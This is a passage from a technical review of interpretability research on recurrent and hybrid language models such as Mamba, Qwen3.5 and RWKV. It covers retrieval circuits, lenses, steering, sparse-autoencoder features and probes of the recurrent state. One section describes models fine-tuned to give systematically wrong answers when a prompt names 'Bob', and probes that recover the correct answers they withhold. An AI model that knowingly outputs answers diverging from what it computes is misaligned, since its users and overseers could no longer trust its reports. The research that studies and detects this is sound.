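where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The part in brackets is the parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and $j = 2$, the parity is 1 and the chosen bit is 0, so the answer is 1. A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer at once. The recurrence tracks the parity, the first attention layer finds $j$ and the second reads the bit.

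At fixed numerical precision, neither kind of layer can do this as efficiently alone. A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers has to store the bits before the input specifies which one is needed. The bit strings lead to at least $2^{n-1}$ different patterns of answers across the $n$ possible questions, so the model's state needs at least $n-1$ bits. A fixed-depth model with only attention can't compute parity on long inputs unless it generates a number of intermediate tokens that grows as a power of the input length.

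### The Encode–Address circuit

An attention layer can find an item only if it has a query that matches the item's key. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found that recurrent layers build this query in hybrid models. They gave the models a dictionary of eight entries, such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. Each prompt ended just before the value, which the model had to produce as its next token. They used 100 prompts in each of three formats.

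Their main models were two sizes of Qwen3.5, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and two sizes of Granite-4.0-H, which has four attention layers and 36 Mamba-2 layers. They first removed layers from the end of Qwen3.5-9B, as Bick and colleagues had done with Llama. Retrieval was no better than guessing unless the model kept attention layer 19, which they call the reader.

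They then intervened on blocks, their term for unbroken runs of recurrent layers. To remove a block, they set the output of its recurrent layers to zero at every position. To transplant one, they ran the model on two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the block's output at the last position from the first run into the second. If this output determines what the model looks up, the model should answer the first prompt's question in the second run.

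Two blocks in Qwen3.5-9B stood out:

| Measurement | No intervention | Encode block (layers 0–2) | Address block (layers 16–18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after removal | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Reader's attention to the right entry after removal | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Answers redirected by a transplant | – | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The Encode block is necessary for retrieval but does little that is specific to it. Zeng and colleagues replaced it with a linear map that treats each token separately, and accuracy stayed at 1.00. In this task, the block apparently only passes on each token's identity and position. Removing it also raised perplexity on ordinary text about 100-fold, so the loss of retrieval is part of a general breakdown.

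The Address block determines which entry the reader selects. Across the three formats, transplanting its output redirected 97% to 99% of answers, while transplanting any other block's output had no effect. To test whether the block shapes the reader's query or the dictionary's keys, the team recomputed the reader's attention using either the query or the keys from a run without the block. The right entry still received the most attention on every prompt when they replaced the keys, but on only about half of the prompts when they replaced the query.

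The last token is the same whichever key the question names, so the block has to get the key from earlier in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the Address block's recurrent states from one to the other, and let the model process the last token normally. This redirected 99% of answers. Replacing the block's input at the last token but not its state redirected none, so the state carries the key.

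This fits with Afendulev and colleagues' results. They erased the recurrent state before the model processed the question, so the recurrent layers could still get the key from the question and build a query. The recurrent state holds what to look for in the dictionary that attention stores.

### Swapping blocks between models

Zeng and colleagues also moved Address blocks between Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H, which use different recurrent layers and come from different companies. The two models represent information differently, so the team fitted linear maps to translate between their representations, without changing either model's weights. As a control, they inserted the transferred block with the output of its recurrent layers set to zero.

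| Address block moved | Accuracy with no block | Accuracy with the control | Accuracy with the new block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B to Granite-4.0-H 1B | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite-4.0-H 1B to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B to Granite-4.0-H 7B | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite-4.0-H 7B to Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The control shows that the linear maps and the MLPs aren't sufficient by themselves. In the first three swaps, a Gated DeltaNet block could evidently substitute for a Mamba-2 block, or vice versa.

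The last swap mostly failed. The larger Granite model has two readers, each with its own Address block, and the team had to run both blocks in sequence without the attention layer that normally separates them. They tested Qwen3.5-9B only up to layer 19 so that later layers couldn't compensate, and with this cutoff its own block gave 0.75. Transplanting outputs instead of whole blocks worked better in this direction and redirected 0.83 of answers.

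### How removal can mislead

In Qwen3.5-9B, the Address block contributes to retrieval even though removing it leaves accuracy at 1.00. Without the block, the reader no longer identifies the right entry, and the correct value's lead over a wrong one falls from 23.8 to 11.6 logits. The model still answers correctly because attention layers 23 and 27 can also look up the value. Later recurrent blocks carry a weaker signal about the key, which is enough for these layers when the main signal is missing. When the main signal is present, they use it, which is why a transplant can change the answer.

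The two tests diverge in different ways across the Qwen3.5 family:

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

(The 9B model's accuracy after removal was 1.00 in two formats and 0.76 in the third, which averages 0.92.)

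In models up to 9B, the first reader passes the query on to later ones, so one Address block guides them all. In the two largest models, different blocks guide different readers, and transplanting any single block doesn't redirect the answer. Removing all five Address blocks from the 27B model doesn't reduce its accuracy either, so only transplanting them together reveals their role. Size doesn't fully predict how much a model depends on its Address blocks. The 35B model depends on them much more than the 27B model does, perhaps partly because it activates only 3 billion parameters per token.

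The number of layers transplanted within a block also matters. In Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting any single layer of the Address block has no effect, but transplanting all three nearly always redirects the answer. In the smaller Granite model, however, transplanting one layer alone redirects 93% of answers.

### Retrieval after the last attention layer

*The Key Handoff* reports a similar division of labour on two-step questions. If a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model must first identify "Alice" and then use her name to find "garden" to answer where the ball is. In Nemotron-H, recurrent layers carry the name forward, and attention layers account for about 95% of the step from name to place, although they make up only 4 of the 28 token-mixing layers. Transferring the changes in eight heads of the last attention layer reproduced almost the whole effect.

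Recurrent layers after the last attention layer can also retrieve a location from their own memory. In Nemotron-H, changing that memory to place Alice in the kitchen multiplied the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" by 2.7, though "garden" usually stayed first because attention had already given it a large lead. The share of stories in which the altered memory changed the top answer from "garden" to "kitchen" rose by 22 percentage points when the team also skipped the last attention layer's update at the final token (*The Key Handoff*).

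Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that retrieval depends exclusively on attention is therefore too strong for some hybrids. Removing attention couldn't have revealed this second route if the recurrent layers depend on earlier attention layers for the key. The effect appeared in four of the seven hybrids tested. It appeared in a 9-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA made by pruning Nemotron Nano 12B v2, but not in the original model. Models with similar architectures can evidently divide retrieval differently between attention and recurrent layers.

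The known mechanisms also do not explain everything hybrids do. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) sorts models' answers by whether they follow an item's position, the word paired with it or a direct pointer to it. Qwen3.5-4B behaved much like ordinary transformers, but nearly half the predictions of RecurrentGemma-2B and Granite-4.0-H 1B fitted none of these three categories.

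## Features, lenses and steering vectors in recurrent models

Recurrent models keep the residual stream, so tools that only read it or add to it should work on them almost unchanged. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) were the first to test this broadly. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, they tried tuned lenses, steering vectors and probes on Mamba and RWKV, and most of the tools worked. It is less clear whether recurrent models also learn the same features as transformers, because published estimates of the overlap range from 5% to nearly 100%.

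### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which decodes a prediction from a middle layer, doesn't rely on attention. It needs only layers that normalize their input and add their output to a running sum, so that the final vector is the current one plus whatever the later layers add:

$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)$$

The logit lens omits the sum, while the tuned lens approximates it with a learned linear correction. $F_k$ can be a transformer layer or a Mamba block.

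Paulo and colleagues trained lenses for Mamba models with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-4, and compared them with lenses for Pythia. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

However, the logit lens gave poor readings in Mamba's early layers. Mamba uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to unembed outputs, whereas the Pythia and RWKV models use separate ones. Near the start of the network, the residual stream is still close to $e_x$, the embedding of the current token $x$. If we ignore normalization, the logit lens gives each candidate token $v$ a score of about $e_v^\top e_x$, which is usually highest for $x$ itself, so after "like" the lens tends to predict another "like".

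This explains the logit lens's errors better than those of the tuned lens, whose learned map could turn the current token's embedding into a guess about the next token. Yet the tuned lens also did worse on Mamba at the same relative depth, at every model size. Paulo and colleagues suspect that the shared matrix causes this too. Training a Mamba model with separate matrices would test their explanation.

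Training lenses has since come to require much less compute. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) learned a low-rank change to the identity instead of a full linear map. This made it feasible to train 482 lenses for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, covering attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. They studied only transformers, but the method should also apply to a Mamba block's output, which has the same width as the residual stream. They also found that the components where a behaviour is most visible aren't always the best places to change it.

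### Steering the residual stream and the state

Paulo and colleagues built steering vectors from pairs of multiple-choice answers to the same question, where one answer showed a behaviour such as sycophancy and the other did not. They used the residual stream activations at the answer letter. They then multiplied each vector by a number between about −3 and 3 and measured the change in the probability of the behaviour.

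The fairest comparison is between Mamba-2.8b and BTLM-3b, a transformer pretrained on the same text. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same chat data. The largest change in probability from steering was 0.15 in Mamba, on questions about the model's survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, on questions about hallucination. Steering had little or no effect on several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal.

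The gap between 0.15 and 0.2 is weak evidence that Mamba is harder to steer, because each number is the largest over all layers, the two numbers come from different behaviours, and the team didn't rescale the vectors to a common length. The 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5 also responded less (though more consistently) than Llama-2-7b-chat, but the two models differ in training data as well as architecture.

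Recurrent models can be steered through their recurrent state as well as the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues also computed steering vectors from the state and added them to it, which changed the behaviour of both Mamba and RWKV-5. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller one than the sum of their separate effects. For Mamba on the survival-instinct questions, combining them slightly reduced the effect.

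The team suggests that steering the residual stream already changes the state, but this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a state coordinate keeps 90% of its value at each token, and steering adds 0.1 to every write. The shift in the state builds up toward $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$, much like the effect of steering the state directly. But with fixed coefficients the recurrence is linear, so adding a further 1 to the state would raise the shift to 2.

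The shortfall must therefore come from a nonlinear step, such as the gate, the normalization or the token-dependent coefficients. Converting logits to probabilities contributes little at these effect sizes. If each intervention alone raised a probability from 0.50 to 0.65, adding their effects on the logits would give 0.78, close to the 0.80 expected from adding probabilities.

State steering can also change what a model writes. For RWKV-5, Paulo and colleagues subtracted the state after "Write in English" from the state after "Use French". When they added the difference once, at the last token before the response, the model wrote a story about dogs in French. This fits Afendulev and colleagues' finding that the recurrent state of a hybrid model carries the requested language. But Paulo and colleagues showed only a few example stories and gave no success rate.

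### Probing for answers the model doesn't give

A probe might recover the right answer from a model's activations even when the model's output is wrong. To test this, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba-2.8b and BTLM on eleven classification tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". The team trained probes on the residual stream for easy questions with Alice, then tested them on hard questions with Bob.

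AUROC measures the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. By this measure, a probe based on the difference between two averages scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM. A detector that used probe outputs to tell hard questions with Bob from those with Alice scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.82) than on BTLM (0.85).

The averages combine very different results across tasks. On Mamba, the same probe scored 0.98 on sentiment but only 0.49 on modular addition and 0.52 on squaring. The Mamba model itself did poorly on modular addition, scoring 0.59 even when the prompt mentioned Alice. But it scored 0.77 on squaring with Alice in the prompt, so the probe missed something the model could compute. BTLM showed the same weakness on both tasks, so Mamba's recurrence probably isn't the cause. The team didn't run this test on RWKV,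 or on the recurrent state of either architecture.

### Do recurrent models learn the same features?

Wang and colleagues, who also found the off-by-one delay in Mamba's induction circuit, compared SAE features in Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. The two models have the same width, tokenizer and training data. The team trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer, which gave 12 SAEs for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. They then ran both models on 1 million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature $i$, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature $j$ whose activity correlated with it most strongly:

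$$\rho_i = \max_j \; \text{corr}\left(f_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, f_j^{\text{Mamba}}\right)$$

The average was 0.74, while individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two models. With the architecture unchanged, the same measurement gave 0.76 between Pythia and a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, and 0.81 between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia.

Most of the gap from a perfect score therefore comes from randomness in SAE training. Changing the model's seed lowers the average by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. The real effect of architecture is probably somewhat larger, because each Pythia feature had twice as many possible matches in Mamba's 24 SAEs as in the second Pythia's 12. The matching features also tended to appear at the same relative depth in both models.

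Most highly correlated features are simple. Features with correlations near 1 typically respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix, while more abstract features tend to score between 0.3 and 0.8. Most features below about 0.2 are uninterpretable. Both models receive the same tokens, so a feature for an opening bracket can match almost perfectly even if the models have little else in common. An untrained Mamba model would be a useful extra control.

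Simple features inflate the scores between two Pythia models too, so Wang and colleagues also compared each feature's score against Mamba with its score against a second Pythia. More than 60% of Pythia's features matched Mamba about as well as they matched the second Pythia. This is better evidence of similarity than the average score of 0.74.

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) reported that 99.98% of the features in a middle layer of Mamba-130M align with a feature in Pythia-70M. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was active. They counted a Mamba feature as aligned if its best score was above 0.35. But all the best scores lay between 0.23 and 0.41, and the team chose the threshold from that range.

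They also didn't measure how unrelated features would score. Two unrelated features that are each active on a share $p$ of tokens score about $p/(2-p)$, which reaches 0.35 when $p$ is 52%. SAE features should be active much less often than that, but without a random baseline the 99.98% means little. No pair scored above 0.41, which is also strange because over 30% of Pythia's features in Wang and colleagues' study had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba feature.

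Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. Comparing Mamba-130M with GPT-2 Small, they reported that only 5% of features are transferable, with an activation similarity of 0.78 and a functional similarity of 0.23. The sentence giving these figures does not define "transferable". They concluded that features that look similar often encode different information.

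| Study | Transformer compared with Mamba-130M | What counts as a match | Result | Result for two transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia-160M | Activity rises and falls together | Average correlation of 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Nagaraj and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Active on the same tokens | 99.98% above threshold | Not measured |
| Sunku Mohan and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Apparently the same function | 5% transferable | Not reported |

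Wang and colleagues' result supports the claim that Mamba and transformers represent many of the same things, especially simple ones, but it doesn't show that the models use these representations in the same way. Two features can be active on the same tokens but affect the output differently, so a high correlation would be compatible with a low rate of functional transfer.

But the 5% figure is weak evidence that the rate is so low. Sunku Mohan and colleagues' SAE compresses 768 dimensions into 230, whereas an ordinary SAE expands them into thousands of features. Each of the 230 units therefore probably mixes several features, and such mixtures might not match even between two similar transformers. Their GPT-2 was also trained on different text. A better test would be to take Wang and colleagues' matched pairs of features, change each feature by the same amount in its own model, and compare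 the effects on the output.

A crosscoder learns one sparse dictionary for both models, so it could avoid matching features afterwards. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applies a crosscoder to a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model, and the crosscoder explains about 87% of the variance in their activations. Researchers don't seem to have tried this yet with a recurrent model and a transformer.

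### Amplifying a bottleneck

Sunku Mohan and colleagues also used their analysis to steer Mamba toward better accuracy. Their method amplifies activity that is already there, so it needs no examples of a desired behaviour:

1. Decompose each layer's parameters into sparsely used parts and look for a spike in entropy, a measure of how evenly the layer uses them. In Mamba-130M the spike is at layer 20 of 24.
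2. Summarize that layer's states as a sum over tokens, weighted by Ali and colleagues' hidden attention. Keep the parts of this sum that vary most across inputs. The team calls these parts subspaces and keeps 668 of 768.
3. Set each one to zero in turn and measure next-token accuracy. Multiply the 435 whose removal costs more than 2% by 5, and the 155 whose removal makes little difference by 2.

The team tuned these choices on general text, without further training. Across seven models and six benchmarks, the average gain was 8.27%. In Mamba-130M, accuracy rose from 84% to 92% at finding a hidden item in a 1,000-token text, and from 66.7% to 76% at answering questions about such texts.

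Other results in the paper cast doubt on whether the method works by relieving a bottleneck. Removing layer 20 raised accuracy from 63.5% to 77%, while removing either adjacent layer lowered it to about 33%. The team argues that layer 20 concentrates information too narrowly, so both removing and amplifying it can help. But it is hard to see why removing the whole layer would help when removing any of 435 of its parts hurts.

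The reported gains are also inconsistent. The main results list a 17.5% gain for Mamba on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, but in the comparison of layers, steering layer 20 left IFEval accuracy at its baseline of 72.5%. The team also trained a modified Mamba that did better on long-context tests, but made seven changes at once and did not test them separately. The gains are weak support for the bottleneck explanation until someone reproduces them.

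### Features of what a layer writes

The SAEs in these comparisons decompose vectors, but the state of a Gated DeltaNet layer is a matrix. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) builds a dictionary for this matrix in which each feature is an outer product, $u r^\top$, the same form as each write the layer makes to its state. A feature can therefore replace a single write without changing anything else in the layer.

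Young tested such replacements in Qwen3.5-0.8B at 4,851 positions across three layers. At each position, he compared the model's normal output distribution with its output when the write was replaced by a feature and when the write was deleted. Replacement came closer to the normal output than deletion did 92.4% of the time, and 88.1% of the time in Mamba-2-370M.

Outperforming deletion is a weak test, however. In layer 9 of the Qwen model, the median divergence from the normal output fell from 1.09 when the write was deleted to 0.40 when a feature replaced it, a reduction of 63%. In layers 1 and 17 the reduction was less than 30%, so a single feature captured only a small part of the write's effect. The features were also unstable, with fewer than 1% reappearing in nearly the same direction when Young retrained the dictionary with different random seeds.

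The method also failed on one head of the larger Qwen3.5-4B, where replacement beat deletion only 48% of the time. That model's dictionary reconstructed the state more accurately than the smaller model's did, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that individual features can replace writes.

Young also derived a formula for how a small write changes the logit of a token later on:

$$\Delta \ell \approx G\,(u^\top q_t)(r^\top d)$$

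Here $G$ is the product of the decays since the write, $q_t$ is the later query, and $d$ is the direction in the head's output that raises the token's logit. The formula doesn't account for what later tokens erase. It predicted the effects of eight features in the small Qwen model with a median $R^2$ of 0.98. When Young used it to choose directions for arbitrary tokens, it got the sign of the change right 84.6% of the time, but the predicted sizes correlated only weakly with the measured ones (0.16).

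Young then used the formula to steer the model's text by writing the chosen direction into the state at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of a normal write. With steering, tokens that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in every 20-token continuation, compared with a third of continuations without it. These tokens were one of four groups of 300. The overall rate rose from 8.3% to 25%, so tokens in the other three groups never appeared, with or without steering. The same edit had no effect in Mamba-2. Young calls this the first steering of its kind in a recurrent layer, although Paulo and colleagues had already steered the states of Mamba and RWKV.

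### The evidence on RWKV

The evidence on RWKV is thin, and most of it concerns old versions:

| Tool | RWKV model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | RWKV-4, 3 billion parameters | Works much as in transformers |
| Residual-stream and state steering | RWKV-5, 7 billion | Works, with smaller effects than in Llama 2 |
| SAE feature matching | RWKV-4, 169 million | Slightly lower correlations than for Mamba |
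| Replacing writes with features | RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | Beats deletion 45.3% of the time |

Wang and colleagues say the lower correlations may come from how they trained the SAEs, and don't claim that RWKV resembles transformers less than Mamba does. Young concludes that features still beat deletion in RWKV-7, but his figure of 45.3% is slightly worse than chance.

When Li and colleagues surveyed RWKV in 2024, RWKV-4 was the version in common use and RWKV-7 was available only as a preview. The successful lens and SAE results therefore come from RWKV-4, which keeps two running sums per channel. RWKV-7 stores a matrix and uses a more complex update than Gated DeltaNet's single outer product. The lens should still work on RWKV-7 because the method needs only the residual stream, but the RWKV-4 results give little reason to expect that tools for the recurrent state will also work.

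## Whether probes of Mamba's gate and state find the components that matter

Probes on the residual stream work about as well in Mamba as in transformers. Researchers have also tried to read two signals that transformers lack, the step size and the recurrent state. Clear patterns are easy to find in both, but they are a poor guide to which components a prediction depends on.

### The state sink

The step size $\Delta_t$ sets how strongly a token overwrites the recurrent state. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, report that $\Delta_t$ is unusually large at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the start-of-text token. They call this the state sink, after the attention sink, the large share of attention that the first token receives in many transformers.

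The two sinks seem to have different causes. Softmax weights must sum to one, so an attention head has to put its weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes this as a widely discussed explanation for attention sinks. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that softmax attention must form a sink on a task where the model has to output zero unless a trigger token appears. Attention without the normalization can solve the same task without a sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) gives a more detailed account, in which averaging over earlier tokens shrinks the variance of every token except the first. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid weakened the sink in that paper too.

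Mamba has no such constraint, because a large step size at one token doesn't reduce the step sizes at others. A large step at a newline may serve to clear the state before a new passage. At the start token the state is empty, so a large step only makes the model write that token into the state more strongly.

Mamba can also have a sink in its hidden attention matrix. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, found that the weight on the first token in Falcon-Mamba-7B grows with depth and dominates in the last layers. They also proved that in a simplified Mamba, the vectors of later tokens almost always converge to the first token's direction or its opposite, even though the model has no softmax. This sink is separate from the state sink, because a large step at a newline reduces the weight of every earlier token, including the first. A large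 weight may not matter much for a prediction, because cutting the first token's link had little effect on factual recall in the Mamba models that Endy and colleagues tested, including Falcon-Mamba.

### Labelling specialists and testing them

Jiang and Zhang asked whether the units with the strongest sink signal are the ones the model relies on. Their units are channels in the original Mamba (Mamba-1) and heads in Mamba-2. They labelled each unit in three steps:

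1. Average the input to the unit's softplus, which determines the step size, over four classes of token: start tokens, newlines, punctuation and words that follow a space.
2. Subtract the unit's average over a reference set of other tokens.
3. Count the unit as responding to a class if the difference is above 0.5.

A specialist unit responds to exactly one class, and a dual unit responds to exactly two. Start-token specialists made up 29% of the channels in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 but only 5% of the heads in a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2. Another 35% of the Mamba-2 heads were dual.

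A unit can meet Jiang and Zhang's threshold of 0.5 without having a large step size. They chose 0.5 because softplus turns it into a large step size, about 0.97, but they apply the threshold to a difference between inputs. A unit whose input rises from −4 to −3.5 would therefore qualify, even though its step size only rises from 0.018 to 0.030.

They then planned a grid of interventions covering four models, six kinds of intervention, seven sets of units, six ranges of layers, four tasks and three random seeds. They ran half of the 12,096 combinations, leaving two tasks for later. They measured the rise in the model's loss on two targets, the first eight tokens after the start token and every position where the next token is a newline. The rise is in nats, where one extra nat means that the typical probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 2.7. Zeroing hundreds of units does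 some damage whichever units they are, so the team compared each labelled set with random sets of the same size.

In Mamba-1, the labels identified important channels. In the 130-million-parameter model, zeroing the output of the start-token specialists raised the loss on the first eight tokens by 3.76 nats more than zeroing random channels did. The difference was 2.13 nats in the largest model. The labels were less reliable for newlines, where intervening on random channels sometimes did more damage than intervening on the labelled ones.

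### A second set of heads in Mamba-2

In Mamba-2, the start-token specialists also did more damage than random heads. Jiang and Zhang then selected an equal number of heads with the highest activations. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, this second set had at least as large an effect, even though the two sets of 254 heads shared only 13, about as many as two random sets of that size would.

The 13 shared heads might have been responsible for both effects. To check, the team zeroed the shared heads and the remaining ones separately, in an analysis they added after the main experiments. The table gives the extra loss in nats, compared with random heads:

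| Heads zeroed | 1.3B, first tokens | 1.3B, newlines | 2.7B, first tokens | 2.7B, newlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-token specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| High-activation heads | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Shared heads only | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Specialists without the shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| High-activation heads without the shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

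The shared heads matter far more than their number suggests. In the smaller model, removing the other 240 specialists did less damage than removing random heads, so most of the heads labelled as specialists were the wrong ones. In the larger model, removing the high-activation heads had no clear effect on the first tokens once the team excluded the shared heads from that set. But the shared heads can't be the whole circuit, because in every column, removing at least one of the last two sets does damage even though those sets exclude them. Neither way of choosing heads finds all the ones that matter.

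The largest effects also depend on the text. The newline figures come from Wikipedia articles, which use newlines very regularly. In the larger model, zeroing the specialists raised the loss on newlines by 7.32 nats on those articles, but by only 1.64 nats on a more varied collection of text.

Heads that respond alike aren't interchangeable, either. Dual heads' responses to start tokens and newlines have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but random heads matched for depth also reach 0.82 to 0.86. Zeroing the larger model's dual heads harmed newline predictions in Wikipedia text less than zeroing random heads did, while zeroing the specialists harmed them much more.

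### Changing the step size or the output

The labels come from the step size, so changing the step size should do similar damage if that signal is what matters. For the start-token specialists, the rise in loss on the first eight tokens was:

| Model | Step size "zeroed" | Step size set to its median | Output zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130M | 3.02 | 0.30 | 3.97 |
| Mamba-1, 2.8B | 1.71 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
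| Mamba-2, 1.3B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.73 |

For both targets, altering the step size in Mamba-2 changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while zeroing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Jiang and Zhang conclude that the signal behind the labels accounts for little of the effect in Mamba-2 but much of it in Mamba-1.

The contrast between the two architectures is weaker than the first column suggests, because "zeroing" means different things in each, as the team points out. In Mamba-2 it removes only the part of the step size that depends on the token, and a learned bias keeps the head running at a default rate. In Mamba-1 it sets the whole step size to zero. The channel then writes nothing at any token, so its state stays empty and the intervention is nearly the same as zeroing the output. Setting the step size to its median is probably a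 fairer comparison, and on the first tokens it had a fairly small effect in Mamba-1 too. (On newlines it raised the larger Mamba-1's loss by 3.03 nats, more than zeroing the output did.)

Zeroing a head's output removes everything the head does, including work unrelated to boundary tokens. A large effect therefore shows that the head is important, but not that it is important because of its response to the start token.

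### Retrieval without the specialists

The specialists also matter for needle retrieval, a task that has little to do with boundaries. The model has to recall a fact hidden in a long text. Jiang and Zhang ran 30 trials with texts of 1,024 tokens and counted a success when the average loss on the answer was below 3 nats. The largest Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models both succeeded in every trial. Zeroing the start-token specialists made both models fail all 30, while zeroing a random set of the same size caused no failures.

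A stricter control zeroed units that had large step-size inputs but were not start-token specialists. Retrieval stayed intact in Mamba-2 but fell to zero in Mamba-1, which means that a different set of units was just as necessary for this task in Mamba-1. The team didn't report retrieval results for the second set of Mamba-2 heads, so the evidence that Mamba-2 has no unique set of important heads is limited to the loss near boundaries.

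### Shared gates as an explanation

Jiang and Zhang suggest that the labels work less well in Mamba-2 because all the channels in a head share one step size. A Mamba-1 channel can specialize in one kind of boundary, while a Mamba-2 head may have to handle several, which would spread the work over overlapping sets of heads.

To test whether larger units alone could explain the difference, they grouped Mamba-1's channels at random into sets of up to 64 and labelled each group by its average. The share of specialists stayed at 29% to 30%, far above Mamba-2's 5%. This is only weak evidence against unit size as the explanation, because the average of 64 random channels is close to the average of the whole layer, whereas the channels in a Mamba-2 head were trained as a unit. The two architectures also differ in state size and head dimension. Training two models that differ only in whether channels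 share a step size would be a more direct test.

One of the team's pre-registered predictions was that at least three of four other sink measures, such as unusually large activations or slow decay, would pick out largely the same units as their labels. They predicted an overlap above 0.4, calculated as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. The actual overlaps were 0.07 to 0.15, not far above the 0.05 expected by chance. In Mamba-2, the measure that matched worst was based on the same step-size input as the labels. Which units belong to the state sink therefore depends on how a researcher measures it.

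### Probing the raw state

The recurrent state should be a promising place for a probe, because it summarizes all the input the layer has processed. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, tested this on a frozen Mamba-130M. They took the state after the last token, averaged the 16 numbers in each channel, and trained a small classifier on the averages.

On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the classifier gave the same answer for all 1,043 validation sentences and was wrong on 322. Its correlation with the right answers was therefore zero. Classifiers trained on the block's outputs, after the gate and output projection, reached a correlation of about 0.25. The state vectors of unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, and Wagh and Singh argue that the classifier failed because its input was almost constant.

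Their other results don't fit this explanation well. The same kind of state vector gave 79.0% accuracy on movie-review sentiment, in a single run, which would be impossible if the vectors held no usable differences. One set of output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 on another dataset, yet a classifier using that type of vector scored 0.246 on CoLA. Cosine similarity can be high just because all the vectors share a large component. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a similarity of 0.9998, but their second coordinates separate them. Subtracting the average state before training the classifier would be an easy way to check this. Averaging each channel's 16 numbers may also have discarded information, because the model reads them with different weights.

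A more powerful decoder recovers much more from a model of the same size. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a second copy of Mamba to reconstruct a text from the first copy's final recurrent state and the contents of its short convolution. For Mamba-130M, the reconstructions scored 98.6 out of 100 for overlap with the original on 4-token texts, 85.0 on 128-token texts and 66.6 on 256-token texts. Some of this overlap may come from the decoder's ability to predict ordinary text. On random sequences of 256 number tokens, which are unpredictable, the score was only 0.5.

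Wagh and Singh's result is therefore evidence about one simple way of reading the state in one small model, and it doesn't show that the state is empty. Even in Hossain and colleagues' experiments, the amount lost depended on model size. The 130-million-parameter model omitted 50.8% of numbers in news text, while a 1.4-billion-parameter model omitted 22.7%.

### State channels that barely affect the output

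Parts of the state do seem to be nearly unused. Menezes and Kyrillidis (2026), in *GHOST*, removed state channels from Mamba-2, where a state channel is one of the 128 coordinates that the model writes with $B_t$ and reads with $C_t$. They scored channel $i$ by how large its contents are and how strongly the model reads them:

$$S_i = \sqrt{\text{average of } h_{t,i}^2\, C_{t,i}^2}$$

A channel with a value of 10 and a readout weight of 0.01 contributes 0.1 to the output, a tenth as much as a channel with a value of 1 and a readout weight of 1.

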